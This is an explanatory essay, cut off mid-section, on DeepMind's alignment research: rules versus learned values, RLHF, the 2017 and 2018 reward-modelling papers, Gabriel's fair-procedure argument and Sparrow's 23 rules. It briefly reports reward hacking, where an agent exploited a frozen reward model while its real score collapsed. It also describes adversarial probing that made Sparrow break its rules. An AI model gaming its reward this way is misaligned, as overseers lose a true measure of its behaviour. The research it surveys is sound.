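# Google DeepMind on explicit rules and learned values, 2017 to 2026

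## Written rules, learned values and DeepMind's early work on human feedback

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system behave in line with human values. Developers can write down what the system should and should not do, or they can have it learn good conduct from what people do and how people judge its outputs. Researchers at DeepMind have worked on both approaches. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. "DeepMind's stance" here means the positions these researchers take in their papers, which need not be company policy.

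A user might tell a chatbot that her father has had a tight chest since breakfast and ask whether he should double his blood-pressure tablets. If the developer had given the chatbot the written rule "Do not give medical advice; refer the user to a doctor," it would decline to discuss the dose and tell her to get help. Anyone can read the rule beforehand and check a reply against it. But the same rule covers a user who asks how to do chest compressions while an ambulance is on its way, when a refusal could be fatal. The developer can add an exception for emergencies, but then has to define what counts as one.

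A developer who relies on learned preferences shows people pairs of replies to questions like this one and asks which is better, instead of writing such a rule. Suppose one reply urges the user to call an ambulance and leave the tablets alone, while the other calmly explains how to double the dose. If most raters pick the first, training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like it. With luck, it will handle the chest compressions sensibly too. But raters without medical training may prefer an answer because it sounds confident and friendly. The chatbot then learns to sound that way, and there is no written rule that anyone could check to find the mistake.

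This example combines three questions: how to express the standard (as a sentence or as many judgements), how to make the model follow it, and who has the right to choose it. Someone has to write the rule or hire the raters, and neither method determines who that should be.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

The usual names for these options come from machine ethics, a field that tried to build moral decision-making into computers well before modern chatbots existed. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) sorted the strategies into three types. A top-down approach gives a machine explicit moral rules or principles. A bottom-up approach has the machine learn good conduct from examples, behaviour or feedback, much as a child does. A hybrid approach combines written standards with learning.

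People can read the rules in a top-down design, and engineers can sometimes prove that a machine will stay within them. But two rules can conflict when both apply at once. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, imagine a drone that can intercept only one of two missiles. One is heading for a hospital and the other for a military building that houses the country's defences. The principles "protect human lives" and "protect the arsenal" don't contradict each other, but the drone cannot follow both in this situation. A designer can rank the principles, as some systems do, so that the software discards the actions that violate the top-ranked principle, then applies the next principle, and so on until one action remains.

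Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, doubt that ranking the rules can make the approach work. Nobody can foresee every case, and each new criterion for overriding a rule is liable to create another dilemma. Replacing the whole list with one general principle, such as having a care robot maximise its patient's wellbeing, still requires someone to decide whether wellbeing means years of life or something wider, and how far into the future to count. Allen, Wallach and Smit, founders of the field, had already conceded in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or none.

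Bottom-up designs save the developer from drafting rules, but they copy the faults in their data. Chaput and colleagues discuss a system that earns extra reward for behaving like the average human in a dataset, but average humans drive too fast and sometimes act out of spite. Collecting more data does not fix this. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) cites the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare and found that people in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people. A car trained on those answers would have learned the same tendency. Because such a system's values are stored in a trained network instead of a text, it is hard to know what it has learned even when it behaves well.

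*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses this division to sort methods. Its bottom-up example is Delphi, a model that learned to predict moral verdicts from 1.7 million human annotations.

Allen, Smit and Wallach recommended combining the two. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) grants that hybrids have practical advantages but objects that, within the written constraints, the machine still learns its norms by watching people, and what people do doesn't prove what they ought to do. Someone must also specify how the parts fit together. Chaput and colleagues describe a hybrid that looks up past cases before it acts. If its records show that drawing 500 watt-hours of electricity was acceptable, a designer has to specify whether 600 is acceptable too. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes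 and Musolesi (2023) found that the popular techniques still clustered at the two extremes. DeepMind had by then built a hybrid, the dialogue agent Sparrow, whose developers combined detailed written rules with rater preferences in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). DeepMind's earlier work, though, clearly favored learned values.

### How a model learns from comparisons

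That early work helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to get more of it. In a computer game, the score serves as the reward. Nobody has a formula for scoring answers about chest pain, so RLHF derives one from human feedback.

It starts with comparisons. The model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, on a large set of these choices. The reward model takes a response and returns a number, $r$. Because its job is to predict which of several responses people prefer, this kind is a preference reward model. A formula, the softmax, turns a pair of its scores into a prediction:

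$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that a person prefers response A to response B. If the ambulance reply scores 2 and the double-dose reply scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks the ambulance reply is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. It is about 0.31 if the person picked the ambulance reply and 1.31 if they picked the double dose. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together.

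Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. A high score therefore means only that people would probably choose a reply over some other reply, not that the reply is acceptable, since two dangerous replies are ranked like any other pair.

Last, developers use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot (the "policy") to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This step can erase disagreement among the raters. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer the ambulance reply, the fitted gap in scores is about 1. A policy that only maximises the score will then give the ambulance reply every time, and the other 27 raters will have no influence. That is fine if the 27 are wrong about medicine, but less clearly so if reasonable people differ on the question.

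*A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes RLHF as still the most widely used way of training on preferences and contrasts it with constitutional AI, which steers a model with explicit written norms.

### The 2017 experiments

Researchers had trained systems on human preferences before, mostly on small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues, a team largely from OpenAI and DeepMind, made the idea work with deep neural networks. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, tasks unrelated to ethics. The agents couldn't see the true reward and learned instead from the choices of human raters, who watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare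 clips consistently than to score them consistently. A typical choice took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

On eight robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought the agents close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward, though the human-feedback results come from a single run of each task. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal in most of the seven Atari games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the comparison agent with access to the real score. Overtaking is hard to discover by random driving, and the raters gave credit for any progress towards it.

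The backflip is the best example of the method's value. It is unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip, but people can recognize one. The authors themselves supplied 900 comparisons in under an hour, and a simulated one-legged robot learned from them to do repeated backflips and land upright.

When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, agents sometimes learned just part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people had to keep giving feedback while the agent learned.

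The contractors who compared the clips judged them with the help of a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For a robot named Ant, the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". Human feedback on that task worked markedly better than artificial feedback that the team computed from the true reward, apparently because of this instruction. A written standard thus influenced the training even here, although it was given to the raters instead of the machine.

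*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same two laboratories, added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. Without using the game score as a reward, the agents beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine Atari games and reached superhuman play in two. The researchers also encountered reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward. When they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. The equivalent in a chatbot would be a medical answer that the reward model rates highly but no doctor would endorse.

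### The 2018 agenda

Leike, Krueger and colleagues, nearly all of them at DeepMind, turned the method into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They wanted an agent that behaves as its user intends, and planned to learn a reward model from the user's feedback and then use it to train the agent. This separates what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it, so researchers can inspect the objective on its own.

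One of the plan's two assumptions is that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. The authors pointed out that machine learning can already handle fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog, and that some intentions may have no precise definition to write down. They also mentioned Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the best-known written rules for machines, which appear in a story that shows their flaws.

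The other assumption is that judging a result is easier than producing it for many tasks. This seems doubtful for long or technical work. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a user would have to read the whole book. Leike and colleagues therefore proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks, such as summarising the plot or checking the spelling, help the user evaluate the harder one. They did not settle whether small errors by these agents would grow into large ones as the process was repeated for harder tasks.

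Leike and colleagues saw advantages in using language to state goals. In discussing systems that infer goals purely from behaviour, they observed that telling a machine you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making yourself coffee at eight for several days while it watches. They also wanted some hard limits. A cooking robot should never use poisonous ingredients, and a large penalty may not ensure this, because a larger reward later on could outweigh it. Blocking the action outright is safer. This comes close to a written prohibition, but they proposed to learn these limits from people too.

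They did not guarantee success, and they called the gaming of reward models possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They also left open whose preferences the agent should follow, how it should trade off the preferences of different users, and when it should disobey. They called these questions the "preference payload" and treated them as outside the paper's scope, despite "their obvious importance". They argued that the method was neutral between ethical outlooks as long as someone could supply enough feedback, and they considered only one agent with one user.

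An agent that understands the worried daughter's intention will tell her to call an ambulance, because she wants her father to be safe, whatever she asked about the tablets. But another user might ask about the same tablets in order to poison someone. An agent that served this user's intentions perfectly would be dangerous, and the 2018 agenda deliberately took no position on when an agent should refuse. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that learning from people's existing choices cannot by itself make an AI system ethical. If he is right, more feedback will not settle when an agent should refuse.

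## Gabriel's 2020 case for principles chosen by a fair procedure

Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, took up the questions that the 2018 agenda had left open. He argued that engineers cannot leave the choice of values until last, and that AI systems should follow moral principles rather than only instructions or preferences. He also argued that, because people disagree about morality, these principles need to come from a process that people can accept as fair.

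### The simple thesis

Some researchers expect to solve the technical problem of alignment first and load whatever values people want afterwards. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis". If it is true, researchers can leave the philosophical questions until later. The 2018 claim that reward modelling is neutral between ethical outlooks comes close to this thesis.

Gabriel's doubt comes from how reinforcement learning works. An agent that maximises its total reward over time has the same structure as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness overall. A right, by contrast, rules out doing certain things to a person, however much others would gain. Suppose a hospital's AI system earns one point for each patient it helps and loses 100 points for disclosing someone's records without consent. If disclosure would help 101 other patients, the system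 discloses the records because it comes out one point ahead. Leike and colleagues had already seen this weakness in penalties.

Gabriel found constrained optimisation the most promising remedy. In this approach, an agent maximises reward within fixed limits, but designers have to specify the limits completely in advance, and trained agents respect them only approximately. Kantian and contractualist theories are even more demanding, because an agent has to understand what a reason is and test its actions against reasons, and few systems in 2020 could do anything like that.

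Some of this has dated. Language models now discuss reasons fluently, and D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) lists relative technical tractability among the attractions of duty-based ethics. But Gabriel said only that it "seems possible" that the method of building a system influences the values it can hold, and that still looks right. A preference reward model only compares replies, so it has no obvious way to represent an act that is simply forbidden. Gabriel kept the simple thesis as a design goal, arguing that engineers should try to build systems that are open to many values but can't assume that systems will be open by default.

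### Why data cannot choose the values

Gabriel considered three ways a machine might learn values without people specifying them, each of which requires a moral decision before training starts. If the machine imitates a moral expert, someone must choose the expert. If it infers values from large datasets, someone must decide whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths. If developers run simulated societies and keep whichever agents behave best, they must decide what makes one agent more moral than another.

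These questions arise because people don't always do what they ought to do, a point critics of hybrid designs had also made. A perfect model of majority opinion in a slave-owning society might well have rated slavery as acceptable.

Gabriel saw good reasons for using bottom-up methods to train AI systems to identify and understand human values. He objected only to the idea that inference from data could settle by itself which values those systems should follow. The same objection applies to written rules, because a rule's presence in a document doesn't show that it is right. His argument therefore gives no reason to prefer written rules to training data, since both need a separate justification.

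Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make the same distinction. They treat RLHF and constitutional AI as ways of implementing a standard, and point out that either experts or the public could supply the ratings or the list of principles. *Justice After Identity* (2026) says that a system that learns to win raters' approval is aligned with that procedure, but not necessarily with justice.

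### Six possible goals

Gabriel next asked what an AI system should be aligned with and compared six answers. Suppose a man recovering from a heart attack tells a shopping assistant to order the week's food as cheaply as possible.

An assistant aligned with his *instructions* might order only a sack of rice, because that is what he asked for, much as King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

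An assistant aligned with his *expressed intentions*, the target of the 2018 agenda, would understand that he wants ordinary meals on a budget. But intentions can be misinformed or harmful. He may intend to live on instant noodles because he doesn't know how much salt they contain.

The assistant could look at his *revealed preferences* instead, meaning what his behaviour shows he prefers. He has bought cigarettes every week for years, so the assistant would add a carton. But his purchases reflect addiction as well as desire, and the same purchase can have different motives. He might buy frozen pizza because he loves it or because he gets home late. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in rare situations, such as emergencies. People also adapt to hardship, so someone who has always been poor may have stopped wanting fresh fish.

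*Informed preferences* are what he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well. He would probably not want the noodles. But the assistant now has to correct the preferences it observes, and it needs a standard for doing so that it can't get from the observations. He may also know the facts about smoking and still want to smoke. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself or other people.

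So the assistant might serve his *interests* and order vegetables and no cigarettes. Gabriel preferred this option to the previous four, because people broadly agree on the main elements of wellbeing, such as health, shelter and social relationships. But an action can benefit one person and wrong another. If the shop's last delivery slot is for disabled customers, the assistant could benefit the man by falsely ticking a box to say he is disabled, even though he has no right to the slot.

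An assistant aligned with *values* does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this, and it would leave the slot alone. Gabriel preferred this goal because moral principles can combine the other goals. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do as they wish unless they harm others, so an assistant following it would obey its user within that limit. Principles can also protect animals and future people, whose claims may not appear in any user's preferences. Gabriel didn't need to settle whether objective values exist, since in practice developers can only align a system with people's beliefs about value.

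Mill's principle would also have the assistant buy the cigarettes, while someone who puts health first would leave them out. The sixth goal therefore requires a choice of values and someone with the right to make it. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on joint work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel (2025) makes a related complaint about the popular formula that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless". He considers it too incomplete to guide systems that deal with several parties, and says it has the wrong kind of justification.

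### Reasonable pluralism

The shopping example has one user, but millions of people with different beliefs may use the same system. Gabriel and Ghazavi call alignment with this range of perspectives "social value alignment".

Gabriel argued against trying to find the true moral theory and program it into AI. He thought it very unlikely that any existing theory captures the whole truth, because each of the leading Western theories either has implications that seem plainly wrong in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even a developer who found the true theory could not prove it to everyone else, because reasonable people hold lasting, conflicting beliefs about value that evidence and argument don't reconcile. The political philosopher John Rawls called this reasonable pluralism. A developer who built a single doctrine into a powerful technology would be imposing it on everyone who reasonably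 rejects it.

Steingrüber and Baum disagree in part. They think certainty about the right answer would justify imposing it, and that a political procedure is needed only because nobody has such certainty. Gabriel thinks the procedure is needed even if the developer is right. If more capable AI one day settled ethics, only Gabriel's reason for a procedure would still apply.

### Three candidate procedures

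Gabriel borrowed three procedures from political theory. He did not pick a winner, and he thought that people could combine them.

The first is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people agree on shared principles for different reasons. Gabriel's best candidate was human rights. One person may support them because human life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering, and defenders have found grounds for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But he conceded that although nearly everyone accepts negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, these only rule things out and don't give an AI system goals to pursue. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have much less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI shopping assistant.

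The second procedure is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. People choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel expected them to choose safety and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. He thought, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between AI's winners and losers. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. But the choosers need to know what they are regulating. They would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant and for a system that runs part of a health service, and nobody knew in 2020 which forms advanced AI would take.

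Rawls designed the veil for the main institutions of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether those institutions include private companies. In a later essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Gabriel argued that egalitarian norms apply to AI systems in some socially important settings. In those settings, he argued, the systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off.

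The third procedure, from *social choice theory*, adds up people's views. Gabriel conceded that this faces mathematical obstacles as well as moral ones. Suppose three equally large groups vote on what the shopping assistant should do about cigarettes:

- Group 1 prefers buying them silently, then buying them with a warning, then refusing.
- Group 2 prefers a warning, then refusing, then silence.
- Group 3 prefers refusing, then silence, then a warning, because it dislikes nagging.

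Silence beats a warning by two groups to one, a warning beats refusal by two to one, and refusal beats silence by two to one, so majority voting produces no winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one condition that seems mild and reasonable.

Gabriel was more hopeful about democratic endorsement, in which people discuss and vote on high-level principles instead of having a machine continually add up their preferences. This can make principles legitimate as well as sensible, because people have actually accepted them. He left open who should vote, in what forum, and whether the voters should be individuals or states.

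Voting is also supposed to improve decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has a 40% chance, a majority of 101 is almost always wrong. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that starts from doubt about whether there is one.

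Gabriel ended with criteria for judging a procedure. It should give no party an arbitrary advantage and include everyone willing to cooperate. The principles it produces should be concrete, stable over time and comprehensive. The procedure should also cope with widespread moral error, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be doing the same. This last criterion is in tension with the others, because a procedure that reflects what everyone now believes more faithfully will also reproduce more of their mistakes.

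### Testing the veil of ignorance

Gabriel and seven co-authors tested the second procedure experimentally in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees, some in dense fields and some in sparse ones, and earned bigger bonuses for bigger harvests. The participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant, which could either collect as many trees as possible by helping in the dense fields or help the most disadvantaged players. Half knew their own field when they chose, and half chose behind the veil, without knowing it. The other three players were bots, although in most of the studies the researchers described them as human.

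| Study | What changed | Participants analysed | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time video game | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 196 | No significant effect |

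An odds ratio above 1 means that the veil made people more likely to help the worst-off. The article reports only that a majority behind the veil did so, but a chart in DeepMind's own summary, *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), puts the share at almost 75%. The chart's description gives the control group's share as both almost 25% and about half the veil figure, which can't both be right. The lower number fits the first study better, since a 75% share means odds of 3 to 1, and dividing 3 by that study's odds ratio of 9.3 gives odds of about 0.32 to 1, or 24%. This is a rough check, and the odds ratios in the two large studies were much lower. The summary also reports the pattern in all five versions of the game, whereas the article found no significant effect in the fifth.

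Participants who chose behind the veil were also more likely to keep their choice. After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. In study 2, some participants had chosen to help the worst-off, benefited from it, and then received a field where they would gain more from the other principle. Of these, 66% kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30% in the control group.

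When the researchers asked participants to explain their choices, those behind the veil mentioned fairness more often in every study except the fourth. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5% and political views for at most 2.5%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil prompts people to think about fairness and does more than make them cautious. This is plausible, but participants gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone justifying help for the worst-off would naturally mention fairness. Study 4 is also puzzling, because the veil still had an effect even though there were no other people to be fair to.

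The experiment hid less from participants than Gabriel's 2020 proposal would. They didn't know which field they would get, but they knew their own moral beliefs. The results therefore show that a veil can reduce self-interest, but are much weaker evidence about disagreement between people with different values, which was the reason for seeking a procedure. Political views had only a weak influence, which is encouraging on this point, but participants chose between only two principles and never had to agree with anyone. Earlier experiments had found support for a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total.

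However, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) reviewed surveys and laboratory experiments in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* and concluded that a majority will not necessarily support policies that give priority to the worst-off. They also found that people have different preferences behind a veil than when they act as an impartial planner. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called their own work a proof of concept with British participants and said that choosing real principles still requires "democratically legitimate avenues". The researchers also told Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*, that they had tested only a harvesting scenario and that results might vary across cultures.

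### Who chooses the procedure?

If people need a fair procedure to choose principles, they seem to need another to choose that procedure, and so on. Gabriel raised this "prospect of regress" when he discussed how to organise a vote. He answered that people can debate the strengths and weaknesses of different proposals and back the ones that do best. He agreed with the economist Amartya Sen that no perfect system is likely.

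This stops the regress only by relying on Gabriel's explicit premise that people are free and equal, which is itself a moral claim. Someone who believes that religious authorities should decide such matters will not accept the veil of ignorance as neutral. Even people who accept the premise still have to decide how much weight each person's claim gets. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, an AI & Humanity Lab talk abstract that starts from Gabriel's view, argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The heart patient presumably has a stronger claim over his own groceries than a stranger does, but somebody has to decide how much stronger before counting votes.

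According to Steingrüber and Baum, the most promising defence of the democratic option would have to establish that aligning an AI system really coerces its users, that this coercion is illegitimate, and that a democratic choice would solve the problem in a way that a choice by experts could not. They suspect that neither experts nor the public will be enough alone, and suggest combining them. The regress objection defeats any claim that a procedure is neutral at every level. It doesn't show that all procedures are equally good, and countries adopt constitutions despite the same problem.

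### Are shared principles too vague?

The other objection is more serious. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed on what these words meant and how to apply them. He also quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who warned that such principles "hide deep political and normative disagreement". Gabriel accepts that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature.

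LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the problem is structural. The more people a set of values has to suit, the fewer values those people share, until they share only words like "justice" and "welfare", which are too coarse for an AI system to work with. LaCroix concludes that institutions will have to keep managing conflicts over values rather than resolve them once and for all.

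Written constitutions for AI models provide similar evidence. Weidinger and colleagues had hoped that principles would avoid conflicts between different values by combining them into one workable scheme. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that existing principles are often too vague to check compliance and sometimes contradict each other. In one exercise that collected principles from the public, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it should not be trained on the principles of "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *Beyond Preferences* (2026) evaluates constitutions for clarity, coherence, fairness and consensus, which at least makes it possible to see when a constitution gains agreement by being less specific.

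Gabriel's criteria already require concrete guidance, and choosing separate principles for each kind of AI system would help provide it. In the harvesting game, "help the most disadvantaged players" was a clear instruction because the number of trees in each field determined who was disadvantaged. A shopping assistant has no such measure. People who accept both "respect autonomy" and "protect health" can still disagree about the cigarettes, and whoever turns those principles into instructions will have to decide.

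## Sparrow in 2022: written rules enforced by learned models

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind wrote instructions of this kind for Sparrow, a hybrid dialogue agent that answers questions and can search Google for evidence. Amelia Glaese, Gabriel and many colleagues describe the work in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

The developers started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Chinchilla continues whatever text it receives, so they gave it a prompt that made it respond as a helpful assistant. They used this prompted version, without further training, as the baseline for later comparisons.

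### The rules

Sparrow has 23 rules. One is "Do not pretend to have a human identity." DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) shortens two others to "don't make threatening statements" and "don't make hateful or insulting comments". Further rules forbid stereotypes and medical or legal advice, and one forbids harm in general. To draft the rules, the researchers studied earlier work on the harms of language models and consulted experts.

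DeepMind split good conduct into many narrow rules to get clearer judgements from people. A rater who only picks the better of two replies may be reacting to a factual error, a rude tone or a dull style, and the choice doesn't show which. Asking whether a reply claims to be human gives the rater a single question to answer. But rules this narrow don't help anyone weigh one good against another, which is what Gabriel wanted principles for.

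### Two rating tasks, two reward models

In the first task, response preference, paid participants talked with Sparrow, saw several possible replies and picked the best. Only some replies came with a passage from a web search, so the choices also showed when people wanted evidence. The team trained a preference reward model on these choices.

The second task was adversarial probing, in which participants received a rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. Someone probing the rule about human identity might ask what Sparrow had for breakfast. In a sample conversation DeepMind published, a user asks whether Sparrow would go to space, and it replies, "No, I'm not a person." The researchers collected 14,576 probing dialogues because a classifier needs many violations to learn from, and polite conversation produces few.

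The researchers trained the rule reward model on these data. It takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input, and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Because the rule's text is part of the input, one network can handle all the rules.

The list of rules goes to the raters and this classifier but not to the model that writes the replies, so Sparrow can't look up a rule while it composes an answer. The rules affect its replies only through training and a scoring step afterwards. The classifier learns what the raters took each rule to mean. The raters lived in the UK, spoke English as a first language and had degrees, so "insulting" came to mean roughly what such people find insulting. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, the data scientist Eugenio Zuccarelli pointed out that what offends one person may not offend another.

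### Weights instead of vetoes

Before it answers, the full version of Sparrow generates eight candidate replies, four without a search and four after one. It then sends the candidate with the highest combined score, a step called reranking:

$$R = \frac{e^{p}}{e^{p} + e^{a}} \times (r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n)^{1/n}$$

Here $R$ is the combined score, $p$ is the candidate's score from the preference reward model, and $a$ is an average preference score. The first factor is the softmax again, which estimates the chance that a person would prefer this candidate to an average one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores, where $n$ is the number of rules and each $r_i$ is the estimated probability that the candidate follows rule $i$.

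Suppose $a = 0$ and $n = 23$, and the worried daughter from the first section asks about her father's tablets. Response A explains the dose warmly and confidently. It has $p = 1$, but the classifier gives it only a 0.10 chance of following the rule against medical advice, and 0.99 for each of the other 22 rules. Response B refers her to a doctor. It is a little less popular, with $p = 0.5$, and scores 0.99 on every rule.

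$$R_A = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0}} \times (0.10 \times 0.99^{22})^{1/23} \approx 0.731 \times 0.896 \approx 0.66$$

$$R_B = \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + e^{0}} \times 0.99 \approx 0.622 \times 0.99 \approx 0.62$$

Sparrow would send A even though its classifier is 90% sure that A breaks a rule. The rules therefore act as weights rather than vetoes, which would reject any reply that scored below a threshold on some rule, however much people liked it. Under Sparrow's formula, A loses to B only if A's score on the medical rule drops below about 0.025.

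The 23rd root causes this. If the list had only five rules, A would score about 0.46 and lose easily. Every rule the developers add makes each existing rule count for less. That is awkward because Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind safety researcher and co-author of the paper, told VentureBeat that the long-term goal was to have many more rules. He expected them to become "somewhat hierarchical", with general rules at the top and details about particular cases below. A hierarchy could help if only the rules relevant to a conversation entered the score.

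Reranking only selects among finished replies, so the team used reinforcement learning to change the replies themselves. The reward is slightly different from the reranking score. It adds a normalised preference score to the average of the rule scores, then subtracts penalties for replies that are too long or badly formatted. In the example, the average rule score is about 0.95 for A and 0.99 for B. A probably breaks the rule, but this lowers its reward by only about 0.04, which a larger lead in preference score would offset. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a large reward can outweigh a penalty.

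OpenAI researchers later changed this part of the design. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which calls Sparrow the most closely related work, also adds rule scores to a preference score, but it fits the weights so that the total ranks sample replies in the right order. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief apologetic refusal must rank above a judgemental one, and a reply with forbidden content must rank last. In the tablets example, with the preference scores unchanged, B would win if the medical rule had any weight above roughly 0.56. In Sparrow's average, each rule has a weight of 1/23, or about 0.04. Even with fitted weights, a reply that breaks a rule might still win if its preference score is unusually high, but the developers have checked that the ranking is right in the cases they thought of.

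### Results under probing

After training and with reranking, Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of the conversations in which participants tried to make it do so. The tests covered 18 of the 23 rules. DeepMind says the baseline broke rules "roughly 3x more often", which would be nearly a quarter of the time. The comparison is more informative than the 8% figure, because any such rate depends on how hard people try. Paid participants are probably less persistent than people who really want help with something Sparrow declines, such as hotwiring a car, one of DeepMind's examples.

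On factual questions, raters found that Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time. They did not check whether the answers were true, because that is difficult even for experts. An answer that repeated a mistaken web page could therefore count as a success.

Glaese and colleagues also trained a version on the preference reward alone, and it broke rules more often. This result bears most directly on the choice between rules and learned values, because it shows that people who simply choose the reply they like can reward conduct that people reject when a rule draws their attention to it. Mu and colleagues met a similar problem in one experiment, when some annotators ranking replies to people asking about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

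Five rules showed no improvement over the baseline: those on medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults and microaggressions (remarks that make people feel they don't belong because of their identity). The paper offers three possible reasons:

- On medical and legal questions, Sparrow often found convincing web pages and based its answers on them.
- The preference reward model had learned from all the conversations, including the probing ones, in which raters may sometimes have preferred a reply that broke a rule.
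- The baseline seldom used insults, stereotypes or microaggressions, so the rule reward model had few violations to learn from.

These are hypotheses, but the first fits the design well. The team had trained Sparrow to support its answers with sources, and the medical rule forbids a sourced answer about blood-pressure tablets. When the two aims conflict, the formula favors the more popular reply.

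### Specific rules against one general rule

The researchers tested whether Sparrow's 23 rules worked better than a single instruction to avoid harm. They used 1,078 dialogues, split almost evenly between probes of specific rules and probes of one general harm rule.

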